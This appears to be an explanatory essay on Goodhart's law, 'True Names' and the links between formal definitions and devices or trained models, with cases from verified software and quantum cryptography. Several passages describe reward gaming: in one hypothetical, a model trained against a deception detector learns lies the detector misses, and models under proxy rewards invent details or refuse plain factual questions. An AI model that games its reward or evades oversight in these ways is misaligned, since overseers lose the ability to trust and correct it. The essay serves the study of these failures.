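# Linking formal definitions to learned models and physical systems: ontology shift, Goodhart's law and the convergence of concepts

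## What is an optimization-robust definition, and what must it be linked to?

AI alignment is the problem of building AI systems that pursue the goals people intend. Most work on it trains and tests existing models. A smaller line of research, agent foundations, studies agents in general, meaning anything that acts to bring about what it wants, and tries to define terms such as "goal", "optimizer" and "abstraction" mathematically. Alex Altair (2025), in *Agent foundations*, describes his own work there as an attempt to understand a real-world phenomenon using almost exclusively mathematical methods. This combination is awkward because mathematicians do not require their axioms to reflect anything in reality, but a definition of "goal" meant to apply to an actual machine has to match something in that machine.

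Some researchers hope for definitions so exact that no amount of optimization breaks them. Even with such a definition, someone must connect its terms to parts of a device or to variables in a trained model, and that connection may be imprecise.

### Goodhart's law

The wish for exact definitions comes from Goodhart's law, the principle that a proxy stops being a good proxy once it becomes the target of optimization. *Why Agent Foundations?* (Wentworth, 2022) illustrates this with a story about a Soviet nail factory. Planners rewarded the factory for the number of nails it made, and within a few years it was making huge numbers of nails too tiny to be useful. The planners switched to rewarding total weight, and the factory made heavy nails that were more like lumps of steel.

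The number and weight of nails are both fair measures of a factory's usefulness as long as nobody is paid for them, because a factory that makes ordinary nails for carpenters does more good when it makes more. The reward changed which nails the factory made. The easiest way to raise the count was to shrink the nails, which the planners had not considered when they picked the measure. Optimization pressure is how hard a process searches for options that score highly on its target. More pressure takes the search further beyond the cases for which anyone checked the proxy. Wentworth also describes Goodhart's law as a failure of generalization, since optimization creates new conditions in which the proxy does not hold.

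He illustrates what this means for AI with a deliberately naive proposal, in which people label plans or outcomes as good or bad and developers train a system to aim for the good ones. People sometimes label bad things as good, so training selects for whatever looks good to them. Under enough optimization pressure, the result is a Potemkin village, a world that looks good on the surface but isn't. Even with perfect labels, the system may learn a target that agrees with the labels in training but differs from them elsewhere. Evolution, for example, selected humans for reproductive fitness, yet humans use condoms. Both problems look minor at first, because the system behaves roughly well in conditions close to its training.

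### The case for "True Names"

Wentworth disagrees with the common conclusion from such stories that every measure is an imperfect proxy and that Goodhart's law always applies. His counterexample comes from secure electronics. Engineers worry that equipment leaks secrets through stray radio emissions, so they design it to have zero correlation between the leaked signal and the signals inside. Correlation, the covariance of two quantities divided by the product of their standard deviations, measures how closely a straight line relates them. An adversary later extracts information about the internal signals anyway, using fourth-order statistics, which are averages of products of four signal values.

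A radiated signal can have zero correlation with an internal signal and still leak information about it. Suppose the internal signal X is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the equipment radiates Y, which is X multiplied by a random sign. The random sign makes the correlation exactly zero, but Y² always equals X², so anyone who squares the radiated signal learns whether X was zero. The dependence shows up in the average of X²Y², which is 2/3, whereas independent signals with the same spread would give 4/9.

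The engineers in the example had the wrong definition of "no leak", and Wentworth replaces it with zero mutual information. The mutual information of X and Y is the sum, over all pairs of values, of p(x,y) · log₂[p(x,y) / (p(x)p(y))]. It measures in bits how much one quantity reveals about the other, and it is zero exactly when the two are independent. In the toy case it is about 0.92 of the 1.58 bits that X contains. If it were zero, observing the radio signal would not change the probability of any internal signal, and no computation on the radio signal alone could reveal anything about the internal signals, however much effort the adversary put in. Readers of the post disputed whether real equipment can ever satisfy this condition, but the contrast between the two definitions does not depend on that.

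An optimization-robust definition is a mathematical formulation that keeps matching the intended concept even under a lot of optimization pressure. Wentworth calls this a "True Name".

For Wentworth, the real test of an optimization-robust definition is to prove, and also check by experiment, that systems which satisfy it have the other properties people expect of the concept. In the discussion under the post, he gave force as an example. A physicist in 1665 could measure force by the stretch of a spring, but needed a reason to trust the spring in new situations. Much of today's confidence comes from the very reliable relation between force, mass and acceleration, which requires good definitions of mass and acceleration too. For this reason, definitions tend to come in groups. People looking for a definition of human values soon end up looking for definitions of optimization, goals, world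 models and abstraction.

Alignment may not need optimization-robust definitions. Competitive markets and reputations got people decent nails long before economists could describe either mathematically. The one-time pad, a cipher that masks each message with a random key used only once, was intuitively secure before anyone could prove it. Wentworth concedes that researchers might stumble on an alignment technique in the same way. But he points out that people also got markets and ciphers wrong repeatedly, sometimes disastrously, and he worries that with a powerful AI system people might not notice the error until it was too late.

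In the market example, nobody needs to write down what makes a nail valuable, because a competitive market with reputations will produce valuable nails. Wentworth calls such an arrangement a "pointer" to the value, and suggests that researchers might find a pointer to human values more easily than a definition of them. Under the post, he wrote that the pointer for nails would break if a factory owner were smart enough to get around the market mechanism, or if the economy were too irrational. In either case, the theory of competitive markets would still be true, but the buyer would no longer be dealing with a competitive market.

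### From an apple to a world model

A reader asked Wentworth why a search for the definition of human values should lead to questions about abstraction and world models, when it seemed to be more a matter for ethics. He answered with an imaginary conversation. A philosopher begins a thought experiment in which Alice and Bob both want an apple. An alignment researcher, who is trying to turn the case into a computer program, asks what "wanting" is. The philosopher proposes a utility function, which assigns higher numbers to outcomes the agent prefers. The researcher roughly accepts this and asks what the function's inputs are.

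The standard answer is that they are variables in the agent's world model, which the agent uses to predict what it will observe and what its actions will cause. The philosopher explains that an ideal agent's world model is a probability distribution over variables that correspond to things in the world, and that the agent updates this distribution as evidence comes in. The researcher questions the word "correspond". He knows how to update a probability distribution, but updating doesn't guarantee that its variables match the world in any particular way. He asks what makes the apple in Alice's model correspond to an actual apple, and what an actual apple is.

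When Alice sees and touches an apple, she senses patches of colour and pressure. These are her observables, the variables that an agent senses directly. The term also covers variables that two different models both predict. "Apple" is a latent variable, one that her model uses to explain her observations but that she does not observe. It explains why the red patch and the smooth round surface occur together. A model's ontology is the set of things and variables it treats as existing. Alice's ontology contains apples, while the ontology of a physicist's simulation might contain only particles.

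If Alice's utility function refers to her observables, a good enough imitation of the look and feel of an apple will satisfy it. If it refers to the latent variable instead, she will accept whatever her model classifies as an apple, which is an improvement only to the extent that the model classifies well. Neither is enough for the researcher in the conversation, who wants Alice to want a thing in the world.

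Another reader thought he was being pedantic. The apple only stood for something desirable, so the programmer could make it an object with a single property, its owner, and give Alice a utility of 1 when she owns it and 0 otherwise. The problem would then no longer involve world models or correspondence. That is right for a program in which an apple is just a record with one field. But a robot that fetches apples has no such record until some component, perhaps a camera with an image classifier, fills it in, and the classifier can mistake a wax apple for a real one without any change to the utility function.

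### The objection in steps

A link maps the terms of a definition to variables in a model or parts of a physical system. People who raise the objection accept the definition but dispute the link.

1. The definition D is correct. It keeps matching the intended concept however hard anyone optimizes it.
2. D contains terms, such as "leaked signal", "goal" or "apple". D holds or fails to hold of a system only once each term stands for something in that system.
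3. Whoever applies D therefore needs a link from its terms to a device or to a model.
4. D does not supply its own link. A person chooses the link or a training process learns it, and in both cases the evidence that it is right comes from an imperfect test, such as a limited set of measurements, examples or human judgements.
5. A process that optimizes D can do so only through the link. Cases in which the link is wrong in the process's favour score as well as cases that truly satisfy D, so a hard enough search will turn them up.

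Let s be a state of the world, m(s) the correct reading of D's terms in that state, and k(s) the reading that the actual link gives. The designers want states in which D(m(s)) is high, but the optimizer looks for states in which D(k(s)) is high. The interpretation gap is the difference between m and k. Because of this gap, D(k(s)) is only a proxy for D(m(s)), and Goodhart's law applies to that proxy even if it never applied to D itself.

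This argument blocks the inference from a robust definition to a robust system, but it doesn't refute Wentworth's claim that robust definitions exist. How much the problem matters depends on where the link's errors are and how large they can get, since a link whose errors stay small everywhere does little harm. People who think the definitions will work after all have the most to gain from attacking step 4. They can look for ways to prove that a link is correct or to write goals that need no link. They can also argue for the natural abstraction hypothesis, the claim that a wide range of minds in the same environment come to use roughly the same high-level concepts, in which case a good link would be comparatively easy to find.

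### Links to devices and links to learned models

In the radio example, the definition must be linked to a physical device. "Internal signals" has to mean certain voltages on certain wires, and "leaked signal" has to mean emissions of a certain type at a certain distance. If engineers forget that the equipment also vibrates, they can satisfy the definition for every quantity on their list while the equipment could still leak information through its vibrations.

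A forum post, *The system you deploy is not the system you design* (2025), gives a general scheme for such failures. Call the concrete environment L and the designer's high-level description of it H, and let A be the operation that turns a state of L into its description in H. A designer specifies a system's role in H, then works backwards through A to find something in L that fills it. If the designer understands L correctly, the finished system's description in H matches the intended role. If not, the designer has worked backwards through a different operation, A*, and the finished system will most likely fill a different role.

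The main example is a noise wall. The builder reasons that a hard barrier between two bodies of air will block sound, and calculates as if sound had the same speed at every height. In the real atmosphere the speed changes with height, and when the air is colder near the ground, as it generally is at night, the wall makes sound waves bend sharply down into the area behind it. At some distance from the wall, the noise is then louder than it would have been without one. As the post points out, Goodhart's law is only one case of the wider principle, so a link to a device can fail even when, as here, nobody is trying to defeat the device. An optimizer makes this worse because it searches for the places where the link fails.

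Wentworth's own programme depends most on the link to a learned model. He wants definitions of "optimizer" and "goal" so that researchers can inspect a trained system and see whether it contains an inner optimizer with a goal very different from the intended one. Training fills a neural network with millions or billions of unlabelled numbers, so even a researcher with a perfect definition of "goal" still has to find out which of those numbers, or which patterns among them, the definition refers to. The usual evidence is that some internal variable behaves as it should on a set of examples. *The system you deploy is not the system you design* gives a hypothetical case of what happens when training relies on such evidence. Developers train a model not to deceive them, but their method for detecting deception misses some lies, so the model learns to tell lies that the method misses. This can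 happen even if their definition of a lie is faultless, because the model is trained against the detection method and not the definition.

An engineer who links a definition to a device can rely on established physics, and the typical mistake is to leave something out. In a learned model, however, the variable that the definition needs may not exist, or it may disappear as the model improves. An ontology shift is a change of model after which the terms of an earlier definition no longer directly name anything in the new model.

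Steven Byrnes, in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* (2026), suspects that this threatens several of the concepts alignment researchers care about most, including manipulation and corrigibility (roughly, an AI system's readiness to let people correct it or shut it down). Byrnes argues that when people ask whether Bob manipulated Ahmed, they trace Ahmed's action back to somebody's free will, which they picture as having no causes of its own. A sufficiently good model of human beings contains no such thing. The better an AI system can predict how a person's desires respond to circumstances, the less sense it can make of the distinction between counsel and manipulation. His current guess is that these concepts have no True Names, or none that would help with alignment. This goes further than the numbered objection, which grants a correct definition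 in step 1.

Wentworth replied that a general intelligence has to split problems into subproblems, and that it can't handle anything complicated unless the parts working on them avoid overwriting one another's subgoals. He concluded that some notion of non-manipulation should arise in any such mind, though he called the argument "frustratingly non-constructive". Byrnes answered that human minds do not consist of separate modules in the way the argument requires. Even if Wentworth is right, his argument is about how parts of one mind treat each other, and a further step would be needed to show how an AI system should treat its supervisor.

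A reader of the 2022 post had already raised the more general doubt that the map between any clean concept and what people actually care about may be messy and non-robust, in which case most of the difficulty lies in the map. The reader's examples included protein folding. The Standard Model of particle physics covers all the physics that matters for it, yet biologists needed AlphaFold, a neural network that predicts the shapes of proteins. The reader admitted that most of the examples were bad. Another reader objected that the Standard Model also covers motion and the origin of species, and that nobody understands either by working up from particles. On this view, the right definition is stated at the level of the phenomenon itself, and concepts generally look messy until somebody finds that definition.

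The history of physics partly supports that reply. Wentworth lists temperature, pressure and electric charge among the concepts that were once vague intuitions and now have robust definitions, and he notes that instruments now measure them too. The thermometer links the word "temperature" to a particular body, and physicists spent a long time improving thermometers alongside the theory. Nobody yet has an instrument that identifies a goal in a trained network nearly as reliably as a thermometer measures temperature.

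## When does a small error in the link become a large one?

The numbered objection above matters only if the link's errors can be large where an optimizer will search. Let U be the definition, written as a score for each state of the world. Let φ be the link actually built, and φ* the correct link. (These were D, k and m in the numbered objection.) In a state s, the true utility is U(φ*(s)) and the proxy score is U(φ(s)). The error e(s) is the proxy score minus the true utility, so it is positive wherever the link makes a state look better than it is.

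### A bound that holds everywhere

A reader doubted that real equipment can ever reach zero mutual information, and Wentworth replied that Goodhart problems are about generalization, not approximation. If a proxy stays within ε of the true utility in every state, maximizing the proxy loses at most 2ε of true utility.

The proof is short. Let s* be the state with the highest true utility and ŝ the state with the highest proxy score. The loss is U(φ*(s*)) − U(φ*(ŝ)). Each true utility equals the proxy score minus the error, so the loss is also

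[U(φ(s*)) − U(φ(ŝ))] + [e(ŝ) − e(s*)].

The first bracket cannot be positive, because ŝ has the highest proxy score. The loss is therefore at most e(ŝ) − e(s*). If every error lies between −ε and ε, that difference is at most 2ε. The worst case is a proxy that scores the best state ε too low and the chosen state ε too high. If true utilities run from 0 to 10 and ε is 0.05, the loss is at most 0.1, and searching harder cannot raise that limit.

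The loss depends on the difference between two errors, so a large error can be harmless. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the simplest case, a proxy equal to the true reward plus a constant. This proxy ranks every option correctly, so using it to choose the best of n options does no systematic harm, however large the constant. A proxy can also underrate most good states without causing a large loss, as long as it scores one of the very good ones about right. Overrating is more dangerous because a single badly overrated state is enough to cause a large loss.

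The ε in the bound measures error in the score, which U computes from the link's output. If U changes by at most L for each unit of change in its input, a link that is off by at most δ leads to a loss in score of at most 2Lδ. This works for quantities such as voltage or temperature, but not for categories. Suppose a robot scores 1 for fetching an apple and 0 for anything else. If the link classifies a wax apple as real, the error is 1, the whole range of the score, so the bound allows any outcome.

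### Accurate only on average

Most tests of a link average its error over a sample of cases. Suppose there are 1,000,000 possible plans, with true utilities spread evenly from 0 to 10. The proxy scores all of them correctly except one worthless plan, which it overrates by 100. The average error is 100 / 1,000,000 = 0.0001. Someone who checks 1,000 random plans has a 99.9% chance of finding no error.

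If an optimizer draws n plans at random, with repeats allowed, and picks the one with the highest proxy score, it picks the bad plan whenever that plan is among the draws. This happens with probability 1 − (1 − 0.000001)ⁿ.

| Plans drawn | Chance that the bad plan wins | Average true utility of the chosen plan |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.001% | 9.1 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 9.98 |
| 100,000 | 9.5% | 9.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 63% | 3.7 |
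| 10,000,000 | over 99.99% | below 0.001 |

With the same proxy throughout, more search helps until about 1,000 draws and does harm after that. Random drawing is a weak kind of search. An optimizer that follows the proxy's slope, or starts with the error's location, could reach the bad plan much sooner.

A reward error need not be extreme for optimization to favor the worst output. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives the example of a language model with three possible outputs. The first two occur 49% of the time each and have true acceptability 0.9 and 0.6. The third occurs 2% of the time and has acceptability 0.4. The reward mixes acceptability with an irrelevant feature that the third output has in abundance, which gives the three outputs rewards of 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64, respectively. Weighted by how often each output occurs, the correlation between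 reward and acceptability is about 0.88, which would look good in a validation report. Yet the worst output has the highest reward, so choosing the highest-reward output from 50 draws selects it about 64% of the time.

The reader who had objected to Wentworth also objected to the 2ε argument. He said that finite samples do not establish even an approximate value of the mutual information, because different machines can behave identically on every test so far and then diverge. His objection concerns whether anyone can know that the proof's premise holds, not whether the proof is valid.

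### Four ways for a proxy to fail

Scott Garrabrant, a researcher in agent foundations, proposed that at least four mechanisms lie behind Goodhart's law. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) gives a simple model of each. A faulty link can produce all four.

Regressional Goodhart requires only noise. If the proxy is the goal plus a random error, states with a high proxy score tend to have both a high goal value and a positive error, so their goal value is predictably lower than their proxy score. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players on height alone. Any inexact link has this problem, such as one that reads a voltage through a noisy sensor. Manheim and Garrabrant consider it unavoidable, but it is the mildest kind of Goodhart, because under simple noise a higher proxy score still means a better state on average.

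In extremal Goodhart, selection moves into a region where the proxy and goal are related differently than in ordinary cases. The proxy may have been too simple from the start, like a straight line fitted to a short stretch of a curve. Or the world itself may change, as when the wind exceeds what an instrument was built for and its readings come out too low. In Garrabrant's geometric example, goal and proxy are correlated, but no state can lie outside a circle centred on zero. Moderate selection on the proxy improves both, but extreme selection ends at the point on the circle with the highest possible proxy, where the goal is exactly zero. A link checked only on ordinary cases can fail in this way, and the million-plan example is a crude version of such a failure.

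Causal Goodhart happens when an intervention raises a measure without improving what it is meant to track. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a teacher who changes pupils' grades without teaching them anything. A robot could do the same to its own link by holding a photograph of an apple in front of its camera. Answer length is a likely case in language models. Informative answers tend to be longer, so a reward model (a network trained to predict which answers people prefer) may learn to reward length. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) points out that selecting for reward would then produce longer answers that are no better.

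Adversarial Goodhart involves a second agent with its own goal. In one of Manheim and Garrabrant's models, the regulator's metric is the regulator's goal plus some other quantity X. An agent who knows this acts first, favouring states that combine high X with what the agent wants. When the regulator later selects for a high metric, the regulator ends up with states that have high X and achieve the agent's goal. Someone who sells wax apples to a fruit-picking robot exploits its link in this way, however rare wax apples were in the robot's tests. The 2022 scaling-law experiments did not cover adversarial Goodhart because the models were not capable enough to manipulate the proxy, and the paper warned that its laws might break down once models were.

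*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* disputes the grouping, arguing that "adversarial" is too broad to be of much use and that the regressional kind doesn't feel like what the original law was about. The second complaint is fair here, because the Goodhart objection depends very little on mere noise and mainly on errors that grow, or become more common, as the search goes on.

### The tails of the error

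Whether noise stays harmless depends on how often very large errors occur. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of a value above x falls more slowly than any exponential, as in a power law, and light-tailed otherwise. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) studied a proxy equal to true utility plus an independent error, considering only states whose proxy score exceeds a threshold. As the threshold rises, the average true utility of these states grows without limit if the error has light enough tails and true utility has no upper limit. If the error is heavy-tailed and true utility has much lighter tails, the average falls back to its value without selection.

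The size of the error depends on the most probable way to reach a high total of true utility plus error. If the two are independent standard normal variables, a total of 20 most probably comes from 10 and 10. If instead the error exceeds x with probability 1/x³, it exceeds 20 once in 8,000 draws, while the true utility, still standard normal, exceeds 10 about once in 10²³. Nearly every state with a total of 20 therefore has an ordinary true utility and an error near 20.

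Developers who train language models on human feedback try to limit such errors by penalising the trained model for moving away from the original. The penalty is based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log(P/Q) over the trained model's outputs, where P and Q are the probabilities that the trained and original models give to an output. Kwa and colleagues proved that when the reward is heavy-tailed, some policy always achieves an arbitrarily high average reward with a divergence arbitrarily close to zero. Such a policy produces outputs with reward above t with probability about c/t. This adds about c to the average reward, while the divergence shrinks to zero as t grows. A small average distance, like a small average error, therefore doesn't rule out large errors in rare cases.

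They also tested two reward models. One, Starling 7B-alpha, scored 16,000 responses from another language model, and the scores looked roughly normal and therefore light-tailed. A direct search for token sequences with very high reward found only small gains. These results are encouraging, but the tests measured the reward and not its error, and the search covered a tiny fraction of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences.

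Light-tailed error does not guarantee that stronger selection on a proxy will keep raising true utility if the error depends on true utility. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, true utility is standard normal and the proxy is unbiased at every level of true utility. The error is normal with variance 4 where true utility lies between −1 and 1, and zero elsewhere. A very high proxy score is then far more likely to come from a large error than from a large true utility, so selection settles on states between −1 and 1. They give the limit of average true utility as 0, but it is actually 1, because selection also favours the upper end of that range. Either way, true utility stops rising.

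Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, treat dependence between goal and error more fully. If the two are jointly normal with variances a and b and covariance c, the average goal among states whose proxy exceeds a high threshold m is about m(a + c)/(a + b + 2c). With a = 4, b = 1 and c = 0, that is 0.8m. The average goal keeps rising with m even though the correlation between goal and proxy among the selected states falls to zero. The paper calls this outcome benign, and it depends on the assumption that the goal varies more than the error. With a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, the average goal is about −0.25m, so it falls as the threshold rises, even though neither variable has a heavy tail.

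In their other example, the goal follows an exponential distribution and the error a power law, with large errors where the goal is small. Selection then drives the goal towards its minimum, which they call strong Goodhart. A lighter tail makes the decline faster. Doubling the threshold cuts the average goal to a quarter when the tail exponent is 3, and to an eighth when it is 4. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) found, for independent errors, that a power-law error with a thicker tail than the goal's makes proxy and goal negatively correlated among the top scores, whereas normally distributed errors do little harm. The thickness of the tail is therefore a poor guide unless one also knows which states the errors occur in. The 2ε bound, however, holds for any pattern of errors that stays within ε.

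### Over-optimization in trained models

In experiments on language models, researchers use a "gold" reward from a stronger model in place of true quality, so that they can see the proxy reward diverge from the gold reward. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, trained Qwen and Llama models of 1 to 2 billion parameters against Qwen and Llama proxy reward models, with three runs of each of the four combinations. Their gold reward was the average score from two larger reward models. For the training runs, they matched the two proxies at about 80% accuracy on preference pairs that neither had seen. They then measured how much of the gain in proxy reward came without a corresponding gain in gold reward.

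After 600 training steps, that share was 41% to 66%, depending on the combination. In one run it rose from 7% at step 50 to 39% at step 600, and the gold reward stopped improving after step 370 but did not collapse. Wang and colleagues credit the KL penalty for preventing a collapse. In an exploratory run with a weaker penalty, the gold reward fell further from its peak.

Optimization amplifies the errors that raise the proxy's score and leaves the others roughly unchanged. In the same experiments, the Qwen proxy gave higher scores to confident details than to honest uncertainty, and the models trained against it invented details about nonexistent studies, towns and companies in 97% to 100% of test questions, up from 83% and 95%. The models trained against the Llama proxy instead left 67% and 98% of plain factual questions unanswered, up from 10% and 21%. The models' tendency to agree with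 a user's wrong answer hardly changed, although the gold reward was much lower for such agreement. Neither proxy scored it higher than disagreement, so the training did not encourage it.

Optimizing a proxy can make true performance fall, not just level off. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a legal reasoning model's proxy reward rose during training while its accuracy on 320 held-out examples fell by 43 percentage points. The model went from right to wrong on 141 examples and from wrong to right on 4. Its answers also came to contain more citations and legal jargon.

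Training a proxy on more data allows more optimization before the true reward stops improving, but the benefit grows slowly. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) trained proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on up to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter gold model. For each of 128 new prompts, they picked the response with the highest proxy score among up to 8,192. The highest gold gain they could reach grew in line with √log M, where M is the number of comparisons. √log M rises by only about 40% when M goes from 600 to 300,000. Growth with log M fits some of the data almost as well, but the evidence is stronger that the gain grows far more slowly than M or √M. Their theory implies that the KL budget should grow only with log M, because optimizing further adds no true gain and risks over-optimization.

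In all these experiments the gold reward is itself a learned model, and nobody had a correct definition to link. But a learned link would be the same kind of proxy, accurate on typical cases and with unknown errors elsewhere.

The test of a proposed link is whether its error has a bound in every state the optimizer can reach, not just whether the error is small in the usual cases. Held-out accuracy, correlations and a small average error are evidence only about the usual cases. To get a bound in every reachable state, someone has to prove it, build the link so that large errors cannot occur, or confine the optimizer to states where the bound is known to hold. The same test applies to a concept that two models share, because both models can be wrong about the same rare state.

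## Can a proven definition fail in a physical device?

Some systems with sound proofs have failed in use because the proofs left out something that mattered. This has happened even though devices and computer programs should be the easiest things to link to formal definitions, since people design them part by part and can often prove theorems about the design.

### A secret split between two signals

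A reader of Wentworth's 2022 post objected to his radio example, in which engineers make the leaked signal share zero mutual information with the signals inside the equipment. The reader pointed out that electricity use, the leaked radio signal and a private key can be pairwise independent, yet an adversary who knows the first two can still work out the key.

For example, let K be a key bit, and let E record whether power use is low (0) or high (1). K and E are independent fair bits. Suppose the circuit radiates R = K xor E, which is 0 when the bits match and 1 when they differ.

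| K (key) | E (power use) | R (radio) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1/4 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1/4 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1/4 |

Someone who picks up R = 1 still has even odds on K, because one row with R = 1 has K = 0 and the other has K = 1. The same is true of R = 0, so the mutual information I(K; R) is zero. The power reading alone is just as useless. But anyone with both readings can compute R xor E, which always equals K. The chain rule for mutual information gives the same answer:

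I(K; R, E) = I(K; E) + I(K; R | E) = 0 + 1 = 1 bit.

The adversary has the whole key. Zero mutual information is still the right definition of "no leak", since the formula gives one full bit when applied to the pair (R, E). The engineers applied it to R alone, leaving E out of their list of observed variables.

Checking more combinations doesn't solve this. If nine signals are random bits and a tenth equals K xor all nine of them, any nine of the ten are independent of K, but all ten together determine it. The engineers also can't require that R be independent of K whatever else the adversary knows, because, as the same reader noted, any two quantities that each carry information share some of it once a suitable third quantity is known. Somebody has to decide which quantities an adversary can obtain, which depends on the building and the adversary's equipment.

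Another reader of the post distinguished two mistakes. Engineers may leave an output or an interaction out of their model, or they may overlook a way to exploit the interactions they did model. A correct definition prevents only the second mistake, but this reader thought it could still guide the search for missing interactions. A reply added that when a proven result turns out false in practice, engineers learn that one of their assumptions failed. This helps most when the failure is visible, and engineers get no such signal if someone quietly reads both R and E.

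### Where verified software went wrong

In formal verification, developers write a specification of what a program must do, and a proof checker confirms that the code meets it. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research systems built this way. Each keeps copies of data on several servers and must return consistent answers even when servers fail.

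They found 16 bugs.

| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Shim layer, the thin unverified code between the verified program and the network, disk and operating system | 11 | The developers took one network read to return a whole request, and a partial read crashed the server |
| Verification tools | 3 | Under some conditions the tools passed incorrect programs |
| Specification | 2 | One check only repeated a condition that already held, so it could never fail |
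| Distributed protocols, the rules by which servers coordinate | 0 | None |

Fonseca and colleagues looked specifically for protocol bugs in the verified systems, in a study that took more than eight months, and found none. Mature unverified systems have many known protocol bugs, so the proofs appear to have prevented them.

Most of the bugs were errors in the link between the formal model and the real system. Chapar's algorithms assume a reliable network, but its servers exchanged updates by a method that can drop or duplicate packets. A duplicated packet could overwrite a newer value with an old one.

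One of Verdi's crashes resembles the missing power reading. It happened in code that a tool had generated from the verified program itself. When one server fell more than 500,000 requests behind, a function that built the list of missing entries ran out of stack memory, which the proof did not cover.

The problem in IronFleet was the definition, which did not require the program to filter out duplicate requests. Fonseca and colleagues switched off the filter by changing seven lines, and the altered program still passed verification. They counted this as a bug because applications generally expect each request to take effect exactly once. The developers replied that they had known about the omission and did not understand the specified property to include this guarantee. Careful specialists can therefore disagree about whether a definition is correct, which is step 1 of the numbered objection.

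The study covers only three prototypes, and there is no way to count the bugs it missed. Within those limits, it shows that proof narrows the search for bugs. The interface parts that contained the bugs were typically a few hundred lines long, while the three systems had 20,000 to 54,000 lines each. Fonseca and colleagues could therefore aim a testing toolkit at those parts, and it detected 13 of the 16 bugs automatically. IronFleet, which had the fewest unverified components, had no shim bugs.

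Developers can also verify the shim layer, but the proof would then depend on a model of the operating system and the disk, just as Verdi's proof depended on the shim. Each step like this is worth taking if the new assumption is simpler or easier to test than the old one.

### Quantum key distribution

The bugs in verified software were mostly accidents. Quantum key distribution is a harder test because people have deliberately searched for ways a device fails to match its proof. Two users, Alice and Bob, exchange quantum signals and turn the results into a shared secret key, which they can use in a one-time pad. Eavesdropping disturbs the signals, so they can use the disturbance to estimate how much an eavesdropper, Eve, could know. They then shorten the key to remove her knowledge, or abort.

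The protocol is ε-secret if p · d ≤ ε. Here p is the probability that the protocol produces a key, and d is the distance from the real joint state of the key and Eve's system to an ideal state, in which the key is uniformly random and independent of everything Eve holds. This condition is similar to zero mutual information but allows a stated tolerance, so it doesn't require a perfection that no real equipment could reach.

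Andriolo, Vasquez and colleagues (2026), in *Quantum Key Distribution with Imperfections*, list six assumptions behind such proofs:

- Quantum theory is correct and complete.
- Alice and Bob have a public channel on which nobody can forge messages.
- Nothing leaks from their laboratories except what the protocol specifies.
- Their random numbers are really random.
- The classical processing of the data is trustworthy.
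- The quantum devices do what the protocol specifies.

The last assumption has failed repeatedly in practice. In one demonstration, researchers forced the detectors of commercial systems to operate outside the assumed measurement model and extracted the full key. Other attacks exploited imperfections in the light sources. The proofs remained valid, but they applied only to devices that behaved as assumed, and Eve could make the real detectors behave differently.

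A device can depart from a proof's assumptions even without an attacker. Primaatmaja, Goh and colleagues (2022), in *Security of device-independent quantum key distribution protocols*, point out that successive signals can be correlated in high-speed systems, although proofs typically assume that the devices behave identically in every round. They use "side channel" for any channel that can leak information but that the proof does not model. The power reading E is a side channel in this sense.

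A manufacturer can add a countermeasure for each known attack, but Primaatmaja and colleagues consider it hard to tell how well these countermeasures would work against a more sophisticated attack. Andriolo and colleagues review a more systematic approach, which includes the device's imperfections in the proof. The proof then covers a range of realistic devices, but the key is shorter. This is an error bound of the kind described earlier, and it protects against the imperfections that somebody has identified and measured.

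### Assuming less about the device

Device-independent protocols instead use no model of the quantum devices. Mateus Araújo of the Austrian Academy of Sciences explains in Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Achieve Perfect Secrecy With Imperfect Devices* (2022) that these devices are very difficult to characterize, so anyone who relies on their details is vulnerable to hacking.

Alice and Bob instead test the devices with a game. In each test round, Alice's device receives a random bit X and returns a bit A, while Bob's receives Y and returns B. They win the round if A xor B = X · Y, which means the answers must differ when both inputs are 1 and match otherwise.

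Suppose the devices came with ready-made answers, a₀ and a₁ for Alice's two inputs and b₀ and b₁ for Bob's. Winning on every pair of inputs would require

a₀ xor b₀ = 0, a₀ xor b₁ = 0, a₁ xor b₀ = 0, a₁ xor b₁ = 1.

The xor of the four left-hand sides is 0, because each answer appears twice and cancels, but the xor of the right-hand sides is 1. Ready-made answers therefore lose on at least one pair of inputs and win at most 75% of the time. Eve could hold a copy of any ready-made answers, so a score of 75% or below does not certify any secrecy.

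Measurements on entangled particles can win about 85.4% of the time. A score above 75% shows that the answers were not all fixed in advance, and a higher score more tightly limits what anyone else can know about them. That limit applies to everything Eve holds outside the two laboratories, so nobody has to list her observations. This avoids the mistake in the xor example as long as nothing else leaves the laboratories.

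In *Experimental quantum key distribution certified by Bell's theorem*, Nadlinger, Drmota and colleagues (2021) carried out a complete protocol of this type with two trapped ions about 2 metres apart. They used 1.5 million entangled pairs and required a winning rate of about 82.6%. The run produced 95,884 secret bits, with an ε of 10⁻¹⁰ for the security of the whole protocol. Badly calibrated devices would have lowered the score and the protocol would have stopped without a key, whereas in an ordinary system such a fault can give false assurance. Provided that the remaining assumptions hold, errors in the devices cannot make them look better than they are.

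Nadlinger and colleagues list four assumptions that remain. Quantum theory must be correct, the parties must keep their systems isolated, they must choose their inputs privately and at random, and their ordinary computers must be trustworthy. The researchers call isolation the most critical assumption in practice and unavoidable in any key exchange. To protect it, they moved each ion away from the optical link before measuring it. Putting the two stations far apart would not be enough, because secret information could still leak at or below the speed of light.

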